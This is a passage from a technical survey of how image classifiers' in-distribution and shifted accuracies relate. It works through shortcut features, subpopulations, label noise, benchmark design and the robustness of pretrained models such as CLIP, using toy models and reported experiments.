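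At a fixed accuracy, a higher ρ means more shared errors and a lower dominance probability. The two arguments still don't conflict, because they explain different lines. Accuracies stay near a line when dominance is low and the shift changes the frequency of examples evenly enough. A moderate ρ makes the agreement line coincide with the accuracy line. Under a scale shift, the accuracy line is exact for every ρ. Classifiers with very similar weights would therefore satisfy the dominance condition and stay on the accuracy line, but their agreement would fall too little to match it. Saxena and colleagues observed this combination when they varied only the order or choice of training data.

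The theory also doesn't require independent errors. In the example with m = 0.6, agreement falls on the line when ρ = 0.4, and at that value the classifiers share more errors than they would by chance. We can't apply these numbers directly to ImageNet or CIFAR-10 networks, because with many classes two networks can both be wrong and still disagree. That lowers their agreement without changing their dominance probability, so networks with heavily overlapping errors may still disagree often enough for the two lines to match.

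## Shortcut features, subpopulations and label noise

Most of the models so far predict a rising trend because the shift affects the features that classifiers use in much the same way, or moves the data in a direction unrelated to anything they learned. A shortcut feature breaks this pattern because it predicts the label on the training distribution but predicts nothing or points to the wrong class on the shifted one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs showing cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A classifier trained on them could learn to call any animal on green grass a cow, which improves accuracy on new photographs with the same backgrounds for each animal but reduces it when the backgrounds change.

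### One stable feature and one that reverses

A classifier with two features is enough to produce a falling trend. Take two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and let

x₁ = 1.5y + noise, x₂ = κy + noise

where the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The first feature is stable. The second is a shortcut, with κ = 1 on the original distribution and κ = −1 after the shift. A linear classifier with weight 1 on the stable feature and weight r on the shortcut predicts the sign of x₁ + rx₂. Its ID and shifted probits are

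z = (1.5 + r) / √(1 + r²) and z′ = (1.5 − r) / √(1 + r²)

| Shortcut weight r | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.67 | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 41.2% |

Dividing the rate of change of z′ by that of z gives the slope on probit axes:

dz′/dz = −(1 + 1.5r) / (1 − 1.5r)

The slope is −1 for a classifier that ignores the shortcut, and it gets steeper until r = 2/3, where ID accuracy is highest. By then, the shortcut has raised ID accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy under the shift by 17.7 points. Beyond r = 2/3, more weight on the shortcut lowers both accuracies, so the slope is positive.

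The trend therefore depends on how the tested classifiers differ. With enough data, training ends near r = 2/3. If a classifier learns the stable feature first, r rises toward this value, and accuracy under shift falls as ID accuracy rises. If it learns the shortcut first, r falls toward this value, and both accuracies rise.

Classifiers can also differ in how much weight they put on pure noise, for example because they had different amounts of training data. If they all have r = 2/3, the noise shrinks each classifier's z and z′ by the same factor, so the classifiers lie on a rising line with slope 0.38. Classifiers can therefore lie on a rising line even when they all depend on a feature that reverses. If the shortcut were as informative as the stable feature, the best ID classifier would weight the two equally, and this line would be flat at 50% shifted accuracy. If the shortcut were more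 informative than the stable feature, the line would slope downward.

### Falling trends in trained models

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, analyse a similar minimal case for linear regression. Their shortcut doesn't reverse but becomes noisier. In the simplest version, the target is y = x + ε, where x is a stable feature and ε has variance 1. The shortcut is s = y + noise, with noise variance a². A model that uses only x has a squared error of 1 on both distributions. A model that predicts x + k(s − x) has an error of

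(1 − k)² + k²a²

If a² is 1 in training, the best choice is k = 0.5, which halves the ID error to 0.5. If the shift raises a² to 9, the same model has a shifted error of 2.5, so it would have done better without the shortcut.

Theorem 1 of Teney and colleagues extends this to many features. Adding a shortcut feature always lowers the ID error, and it raises the shifted error if the feature's noise variance changes enough. In the example, the change is large enough when a² exceeds 3. The theorem states its condition in terms of the size of the change, but in the example only an increase in the variance can raise the shifted error.

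The two errors can fall together before they move in opposite directions. In the example, both fall as k rises from 0 to 0.1, with the shifted error going from 1 to 0.9. The shifted error then rises as k increases further.

Teney and colleagues looked for such patterns in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task on which the results of separately trained networks vary widely. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every pretrained network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as ID accuracy rose, although the ID accuracies covered only a narrow range.

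They then trained last layers together in sets of 24, with a penalty that discourages any two from responding to the same directions in feature space. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. Accuracy under shift rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell, as in the regression example.

Earlier studies could easily have missed these falling trends. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten pretrained networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical band with nearly equal ID accuracy. The trends were no longer visible because the differences between pretrained networks were larger than the trend within each one. Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards models with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better shifted accuracy. Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help either,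 since different architectures often learn similar features.

Teney and colleagues found mixed results on five other datasets, where they used standard architectures, ordinary training and some common methods for rebalancing or mixing the training data. They recorded accuracy after each pass through the data.

| Task | Change at test | Relation between accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting preprint abstracts by subject | Later period | Clear trade-off |
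| Waterbirds, two types of bird | Reversed link between bird and background | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst-performing group | Trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal for linear classifiers |
| Yearbook portraits | Later period | Mostly rising, small trade-off among the best |
| Predicting hospital readmission | Later period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse patterns, though to different extents. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset built to contain a shortcut. The results for Waterbirds and CivilComments use worst-group accuracy, which is a harsher measure than average accuracy under shift. The preprint abstracts are the best natural example, because the shift is simply the passage of time. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of inverse patterns is hard to estimate. Their results show that the patterns exist and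 that studying one fully trained model per architecture is a poor way to find them.

They also suggest an informal ordering by size, in which small shifts give rising lines, larger ones give scatter or falling trends as more features become misleading, and extreme shifts give a flat line because nothing learned in training remains useful. But the trend doesn't depend only on the shift's size. In the Gaussian model, a large shift that multiplies all the noise by the same factor still gives an exact rising line, while a change in one heavily used feature can reverse the trend.

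### Curves from two subpopulations

Some shifts only change the proportions of existing kinds of examples. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied such shifts in six image datasets, each with a majority and a minority subpopulation. In a typical case, the majority makes up 90% of the original distribution and 50% of the shifted one. They trained 500 networks per dataset, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths.

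Each overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two subpopulations. If minority accuracy changes by q points for each point gained on the majority, the slope of the usual plot is

(0.5 + 0.5q) / (0.9 + 0.1q)

The slope is 1 when q = 1, 0.56 when q = 0, and zero when q = −1. The slope is therefore negative only if minority accuracy drops faster than majority accuracy rises, so overall accuracy can rise while minority accuracy steadily falls.

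Liang and colleagues plotted the two subpopulation accuracies against each other and found that the points lay close to a curve, which they call a "moon shape". The curve bent more strongly on the three datasets with a shortcut, such as one where most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. In some cases, minority accuracy fell before it rose.

The two-feature classifier can reproduce this. Let the majority be the examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the minority those on which it points the wrong way. Majority accuracy is then the ID accuracy from the first table, and minority accuracy is the shifted accuracy. Suppose that training picks up the shortcut first and the stable feature later:

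| Classifier | Majority | Minority | ID (90/10) | Shifted (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Shortcut only | 84.1% | 15.9% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| r = 2 | 94.1% | 41.2% | 88.8% | 67.6% |
| r = 1 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 92.9% | 80.0% |
| r = 0.5 | 96.3% | 81.4% | 94.8% | 88.9% |

As ID accuracy rises, shifted accuracy is flat at first and then climbs increasingly steeply. Learning the shortcut raises ID accuracy by 27 points without improving shifted accuracy, because every gain on the majority is matched by a loss on the minority. Learning the stable feature then raises shifted accuracy much faster than ID accuracy.

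Liang and colleagues simulated data of the same type, with many stable features and many shortcut features, and logistic regression produced a similar curve. Strengthening the shortcut bent the curve more. But the simulation only approximately matches the experiments with real networks. When training converged, all the simulated classifiers had close to 100% accuracy on both subpopulations, whereas real networks still formed a curve after the longest training. The simulation also defines the majority as in the table, while in the photographs each subpopulation is a setting, such as indoors, that contains both classes.

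This example also shows why the probit transform can fail to straighten the curve. If minority accuracy falls and then recovers as majority accuracy rises, no increasing transformation of the axes, including the probit, can make the relation linear, because it can't turn a fall into a rise. The overall accuracies in the table never fall, but their relation is still curved after the probit transform, with a slope that goes from zero to about 2.4.

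On the three datasets without a shortcut, the minority subpopulation was only rare, and the curve became close to linear on probit axes. If no feature helps one subpopulation at the expense of the other, better classifiers are more accurate on both. That alone guarantees that the curve rises, but not that it is linear.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of the shortcut using aeroplanes, birds, cars and horses from CIFAR-10. Models had to classify each image as air or land, and the shortcut was whether it showed a vehicle or an animal. The training set always had 10,000 images, split equally between the two classes, and 6,000 of them showed vehicles. Only the strength of the association between vehicles and one class changed. The stronger the association, the more curved the relation became. This is better evidence than the comparison between datasets, because the datasets also differ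 in many other ways.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. Let a₁ and a₀ be a classifier's accuracies on the two classes, and let c and c′ be the shares of the first class in the majority and the minority. They prove that

accuracy gap = |c − c′| · |a₁ − a₀|

For example, suppose cats make up 75% of the indoor photographs and 25% of the outdoor ones, and a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is then 92.5% indoors and 87.5% outdoors. The bend could arise because moving a classifier's decision threshold trades a₁ against a₀ along a curve, although Liang and colleagues acknowledge that different networks need not lie on one such curve. More seriously, the proof assumes that indoor and outdoor cats look alike to the classifier, which rules out any use of the background. The proof therefore describes the effect of different class proportions, and the two-feature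 model is a better account of a shortcut.

When models rely on shortcuts, the agreement between them also overestimates their accuracy under shift. Liang and colleagues found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly on the datasets without shortcuts but exceeded it on those with them. Models that rely on the same background make the same mistakes, so they continue to agree.

### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

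Shortcuts can reverse the trend, yet many benchmarks show a rising line. Salaudeen and colleagues, in their audit of benchmarks, attribute this to the choice of test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. Essentially, the shift must change the link between shortcut and label in a way that lowers the accuracy of models that use the shortcut. They argue that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold.

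In the two-feature model, the best ID classifier (r = 2/3) has lower shifted accuracy than one that ignores the shortcut only when κ drops from 1 to below 0.45. If the shift halves the shortcut's strength, the classifier that uses it has 93.6% shifted accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the one that doesn't. However informative the shortcut is in this model, a shift that removes less than half of its strength can't make the best ID classifier worse than the one that ignores it. Using the shortcut will therefore improve accuracy on a benchmark with a mild shift of this kind.

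Whether the trend rises depends on the models tested as well as the shift. With κ = −1, using the shortcut lowers accuracy by 17.7 points, so the shift clearly exposes it. But classifiers that all have r = 2/3 and differ only in noise still lie exactly on a rising line. The trend falls or breaks down if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the shortcut. A rising line is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that a benchmark doesn't test for shortcuts.

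A second piece of evidence is that ordinary training is hard to beat on these benchmarks. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all of them. If relying on shortcuts lowered accuracy on the test data, methods designed to avoid them should outperform ordinary training. These methods may also fail to do so because they don't remove shortcuts very well. Liang and colleagues' experiments give this explanation some support, since three such methods produced the same curved relation as ordinary training.

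Many researchers instead interpret the rising lines as evidence that correlations that help in distribution and hurt under shift are rare in practice, as Salaudeen and colleagues note in their work on aggregation. Many benchmark shifts come from real changes of hospital, camera or year, so their designers didn't have to invent a harmless shift. In a large study of fine-tuned networks, discussed by Teney and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues found a clear linear trend on only some datasets but reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any. Mania and Sra's account is compatible with this view because its closeness condition is most plausible for mild shifts.

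The two sides largely agree about the overall trends on existing benchmarks but disagree about whether those benchmarks resemble the shifts that classifiers will meet in use. The inverse trend on preprint abstracts and the subsets found by OODSelect are evidence against the strongest version of the optimistic view, but they don't show how common harmful shifts are. Estimating that would require a sample of shifts chosen without regard to the trends they produce. Salaudeen and colleagues instead recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change established correlations. This is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but it would reveal little about how often such changes happen.

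*OoD-Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of shift. A diversity shift brings in new kinds of input, such as sketches after training on photographs, and dominates datasets such as PACS and VLCS. A correlation shift changes how a feature is related to the label. The standard example is Colored MNIST, where handwritten digits are red or green and the colour is a shortcut. If accuracy under a diversity shift rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, that is only weak evidence that accuracy under a correlation shift will too.

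*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a test in which models did well on two versions of Colored MNIST where colour had a strong positive correlation with the label, and badly on a third where the correlation was reversed. A large gap between worst-case and typical performance remained after adding training images with a weaker positive correlation, but adding images with a reversed correlation nearly closed it. The trend under a correlation shift can therefore depend on whether the training data contain any examples that contradict the shortcut.

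The effect of a shortcut also depends on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ordinary training on Colored MNIST with a reference model that can't use colour because it was trained on grey images. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy under shift and the reference model reached 82%. With 2,000 images, ordinary training nearly caught up, at 90% compared with 93%. The paper suggests that methods for removing shortcuts should work best when a few strongly shifting features cause the errors, as in Colored MNIST or Waterbirds, and less well on the subtler, high-dimensional shifts in the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested.

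### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

More training data can also lower accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows how this can happen when a classifier fits training labels that are wrong. A few signal features determine the true label, and many nuisance features are unrelated to it. Because the signal features predict the true label, a linear classifier can fit a mislabelled example only by using the nuisance features. If 20% of labels are wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to fit, and the classifier puts weight on more nuisance features.

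These weights do little harm on the original distribution because the nuisance features vary independently around zero. Their contributions mostly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of features. If a shift moves each feature slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the contributions add up instead, and the total grows in proportion to the number of features.

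The main theorem turns this into a lower bound on error. Let m be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weights wᵢ, and let νᵢ be the average shift of feature i. The shift leaves the signal features alone and moves the nuisance features independently, with random variation of size at most σ in each (more exactly, σ is a subgaussian parameter). The three conditions are:

- Every non-zero nuisance weight has a size between τ and M.
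- The weights point against the average shift, so that −Σwᵢνᵢ ≥ γ · Σ|wᵢ| for some positive γ.
- No input has a positive score above C, where C ≤ τγm.

For every input that the classifier puts in the positive class, the probability that the shift changes the prediction is then at least

1 − exp(−Γ), with Γ = (τγm − C)² / (2σ²M²m)

The first two conditions imply that the shift lowers the average score by at least τγm. The random part of the change has a standard deviation of at most σM√m. The quantity Γ is half the square of the remaining distance below zero, measured in units of that standard deviation. The bound then follows from a standard inequality for sums of independent variables.

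Suppose that every nuisance weight has size 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 1 and C = 2:

| Nuisance features used | Average fall in score | Lower bound on changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 200 | 5 | 89% |
| 400 | 10 | over 99.9% |

If the nuisance features have a variance of 0.1 on the original distribution, 400 of them add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.63 to the score. A classifier can tolerate that much noise if its signal features separate the classes well, but it can't tolerate an average change of 10 in the score.

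The bound covers only inputs with positive scores. The same shift lowers negative scores further, so those predictions stay negative. In a task with two equally common classes, the theorem therefore describes a fall from nearly perfect accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy could fall much lower only if the shift affected the two classes differently. A corollary allows some inputs to have large scores, and guarantees that a share of predictions changes, proportional to the share of inputs with small scores.

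A further result supports the link between label noise and nuisance weights. It gives conditions under which the smallest set of weights that fits every noisy label exactly has at least one large nuisance weight. The main theorem requires every nuisance weight in use, not just one, to have a minimum size. The simulations come closer to meeting this requirement by using an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many small weights to zero.

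The simulated data have one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. With correct labels, larger training sets raised both ID accuracy and accuracy under shift. With noisy labels, larger training sets still raised ID accuracy (measured on correctly labelled examples) but lowered accuracy under shift, so the two accuracies became almost inversely related.

However, the simulation shifts each nuisance feature against the sign of the weight that the tested classifier has learned for it. The simulation therefore tests each classifier on its own shifted distribution, chosen to lower that classifier's accuracy, as in the adversarial example for the Gaussian model.

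The inverse relation depended on the shift's direction. It held while the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and the usual positive relation returned as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random direction in 299 dimensions is typically within about three degrees of perpendicular to the most harmful one, so a random shift should preserve the positive relation, as in the theorem of Miller and colleagues. Label noise makes a classifier vulnerable, but the relation inverts only if the shift also points close enough to a harmful direction.

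The experiments on images avoid this problem because the shift is the same for all models. On Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* compares networks of different widths, all trained until they fit every label. Their ID and shifted accuracies were positively related when few labels were wrong and negatively related when many were.

A larger experiment used over 400 pretrained networks fine-tuned on satellite images, in which the region predicted the type of site for 90% of the training data:

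| Training labels | Region as a shortcut | All training labels fitted | Relation between accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |
| Noisy | No | Yes | Almost none |

On these images, neither the shortcut nor the noise alone reversed the trend. Stopping training early or using stronger regularisation preserved a positive relation even with both present. The theorem doesn't involve shortcuts, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* suggests a connection, because a network that relies on an easy shortcut may treat the remaining features as irrelevant, leaving more of them free for memorising wrong labels. The experiments don't test this directly.

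The noise level was also extreme, with each label corrupted with probability 0.5. The results don't show how much noise it takes to reverse a trend in an ordinary dataset, where far fewer labels are usually wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, ask whether methods designed for distribution shift have an advantage over ordinary training when labels are noisy. Like Salaudeen and colleagues, they start from the lack of clear evidence that such methods do better on standard benchmarks. If those benchmarks have fairly clean labels, they would not reveal an advantage that appears only with noisy ones.

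## Models trained on other data

The explanations so far mainly concern classifiers trained only on the original distribution D. Many classifiers now start from a network pretrained on other images, often from a much larger collection. These models are a useful test because the explanations differ on why they might deviate from the linear trend.

### What the accounts predict

In the Gaussian model, a classifier can deviate from the linear trend if its pretraining data contain information about the shift's direction Δ. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding training examples from a third distribution, with class means μ′ + βΔ̃, where Δ̃ is another random direction.

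We can calculate the effect for a simple classifier whose weights are the sum of y·x over its training examples. Suppose n examples come from D and m from the third distribution. If μ has length 1, as in the simulation, the weights are

(n + αm)μ + βm(Δ + Δ̃) + noise

In high dimensions the three vectors are nearly perpendicular, so

z′ ≈ (1/γ) · (α + β²m/(n + αm)) · z

With the simulation's values of α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.70 without extra data and 0.85 when extra data makes up half the training set. Classifiers trained on the same mixture therefore form their own line, and adding more data from D moves that line back towards the original one. The simulation used logistic regression with 0, 50 or 100 extra examples, and the classifiers trained with each amount roughly followed their own line. The extra data raised accuracy under shift but lowered in-distribution (ID)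 accuracy.

Under the shared-error account, a model can fall off the line if its errors differ from those of other models, or if including it breaks the closeness condition. Mania and Sra guessed in 2021 that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had unusual errors, but they didn't test this. The difficulty model can explain a classifier off the line only by dropping its single order of difficulty, so that some images that are hard for other classifiers are easy for that one. The theory of regularised linear models gives each feature space its own curve, so it gives no reason to expect a pretrained network to stay on the line.

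### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet by continuing to train them on labelled examples from D. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, the fine-tuned networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line. The result was the same for the FMoW satellite images, but on the iWildCam wildlife photographs the fine-tuned networks followed a different line. Those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, were above the trend of those trained without it, although the best networks on both test sets used none.

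Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks learn from ImageNet to recognise things from many viewpoints. This would help with camera-trap images from new places but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. The conjecture fits the Gaussian account if viewpoint is part of Δ, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Miller and colleagues also tested zero-shot models, which classify images without training on labelled examples from the task. CIFAR-10's ten classes correspond to groups of ImageNet classes, so an ImageNet network can classify CIFAR-10 images if we restrict its answers to those groups. On CIFAR-10.2, these networks formed their own line, above the usual one but still below the diagonal. They conclude that ordinary classifiers lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 partly because training on CIFAR-10 favours the CIFAR-10 test set, and partly because the new images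 are harder for current methods.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, networks that learned the ten classes from ImageNet photographs alone would fall on the same line as the zero-shot networks, since they had no more exposure to CIFAR-10 images. But they appeared to be closer to the ordinary line.

Training on images from the same source as the shifted test set isn't enough to move a model off the line either. CIFAR-10 and its reproductions all come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. One network that also learned from unlabelled images in this collection fell exactly on the CIFAR-10.2 line. Miller and colleagues suggest that selecting those images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 may have removed the extra variety.

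### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP attracted attention because it was well above the ImageNet line. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP loses about 6. CLIP differs from these classifiers in several ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the possible causes.

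One test of the effect of captions used 463,622 ImageNet training images whose original titles, descriptions and tags had been recovered from the photo site Flickr. One group of models was trained on the images with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most shifts, both groups followed the same trend, far below CLIP. Starting with CLIP's own pretrained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

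Fang and colleagues next tried to obtain effective robustness without a language model. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, which they had labelled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP training on the full dataset gave 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

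The other proposed causes also failed to explain CLIP's effective robustness. Changing the text prompts that CLIP uses to name each class increased effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, and mixing random guesses into a model's predictions does the same. Training on ImageNet images with CLIP's type of loss gave little or no effective robustness. Dataset size alone was already an unlikely cause, since training on random subsets of a dataset moves models along the line.

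Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness gains come almost entirely from its training distribution, which they think helps because it is more diverse. Their experiments support the first conclusion well, but the diversity explanation is less certain because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many other ways and the experiments don't vary diversity by itself.

### Robustness that fades with fine-tuning

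More data doesn't always move a model off the line. Taori and colleagues found that most of the highly accurate ImageNet models with positive effective robustness were trained on much more data than usual, but that some models trained on extra data had no effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found a likely reason by measuring effective robustness after each pass through the fine-tuning data.

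In networks pretrained on large datasets, effective robustness typically peaked during training and then declined, even while accuracy was still improving on both test sets. By the end of training, it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage. Researchers who test only fully trained networks can therefore miss most of the effective robustness that pretraining provides.

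Andreassen and colleagues also evaluated a zero-shot network pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images. The network's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 matched CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions aren't necessary.

None of their attempts to preserve effective robustness at high accuracy worked. In one, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than without them. Forgetting the old task therefore doesn't seem to cause the loss of robustness.

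These experiments are from 2021 and 2022, and later work complicates their findings. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning across six types of training image. Training only the last layer gave the lowest robustness to shifted images, at 61%, and training the whole network gave the highest, at 73%. The other methods differed little. If changing the pretrained network always destroyed robustness, training only the last layer should have done best. But a method that is less accurate everywhere will also score lower under shift, so we can infer little about effective robustness from these percentages without correcting for ID accuracy.

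### Which test set counts as in-distribution

The usual baseline for effective robustness assumes that one test set is in-distribution for every model, which is false when models are trained on different data. Suppose there are two sources of images, A and B, and each classifier is trained on one of them. For a classifier with skill s, the probit of its accuracy is s on the source it was trained on, s − 0.5 on the other, and s − 0.8 on a shifted test set.

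| Training source | Skill | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 57.9% |
| B | 1 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 57.9% |
| A | 0.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| B | 0.5 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 38.2% |

If we use A as the ID test set, the second and third classifiers have equal ID accuracy, and the one trained on B appears to have almost 20 points of effective robustness. If we use B, the first and fourth have equal ID accuracy, and the one trained on A appears more robust. This happens because each classifier does worse on the source it wasn't trained on, which makes its shifted accuracy look high by comparison, even though neither source produces more robust classifiers.

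*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real models. When ImageNet was the ID test set, models trained on YFCC mostly had higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet with the same ID accuracy. When held-out YFCC images were the ID test set, the order was mostly reversed.

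They propose predicting shifted accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The baseline is then a plane instead of a line. In the example above, all four classifiers lie exactly on such a plane on probit axes, with both weights equal to 0.5 and b = −0.55. The next table gives Shi and colleagues' results for 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million captioned web images from the LAION collection, or on mixtures of the two. The last two columns give the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

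| Shifted test set | R², line | R², plane | LAION models, line | LAION models, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

The fit included the LAION models, which pulls their residuals towards zero, so models left out of the fit are a better check. Published CLIP-type models trained on LAION were 39.8 points above the line on ImageNet-R but only 7.5 above the plane. Averaged over all four test sets, their advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. Networks made by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning kept more of their advantage, 4.7 points on average for LAION models. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of such a network is unclear.

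Fitting a plane also changes what effective robustness measures. If LAION contains many sketches, for example, then accuracy on held-out LAION images partly measures skill at recognising sketches, and controlling for it removes a real benefit of the training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted test sets may be more familiar to models with such broad training. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches should still prefer the one that scores higher on them, whatever its effective robustness. The method also requires a test set from each model's training distribution, which outsiders can't build when the data are private, as they are for the original CLIP.

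### Predictions that could have failed

The original difficulty model fails this test. Zero-shot ImageNet networks and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks can have the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 but different accuracies on CIFAR-10.2, which would be impossible if each network had a single skill. Giving every training source its own order of difficulty would fix this, but the model could then fit any collection of lines. A version that gives each network two skills, one for each source, makes a more specific prediction. If shifted accuracy depends on a fixed combination of the two skills, the points must lie on a plane, and for Shi and colleagues' models they nearly do.

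The shared-error account made a riskier prediction, which would have failed if Andreassen and colleagues had found a model well above the line that made ordinary errors and satisfied the closeness condition. Instead, both their pretrained network and zero-shot CLIP made unusual errors, and zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8% of the images that every ordinary model got wrong. But the account doesn't predict whether a dissimilar model will be above, below or on the line, so the fine-tuned CLIP model that stayed on the line is not evidence against the account.

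The Gaussian account is right that models trained only on D should stay on the line while other data can move them off it. It can't be tested further, because nobody knows how to measure a deep network's alignment with Δ. If the satellite networks had left the line and the wildlife networks had stayed on it, the account could have explained that equally well. The simple classifier at the start of this section gives more definite predictions. Its extra robustness fades as the share of data from D grows, which resembles what happens during fine-tuning. It should also keep some of that robustness if the old data stay in the training mixture, but the ResNet-18 that continued to train on ImageNet images kept no more robustness than the one that didn't.
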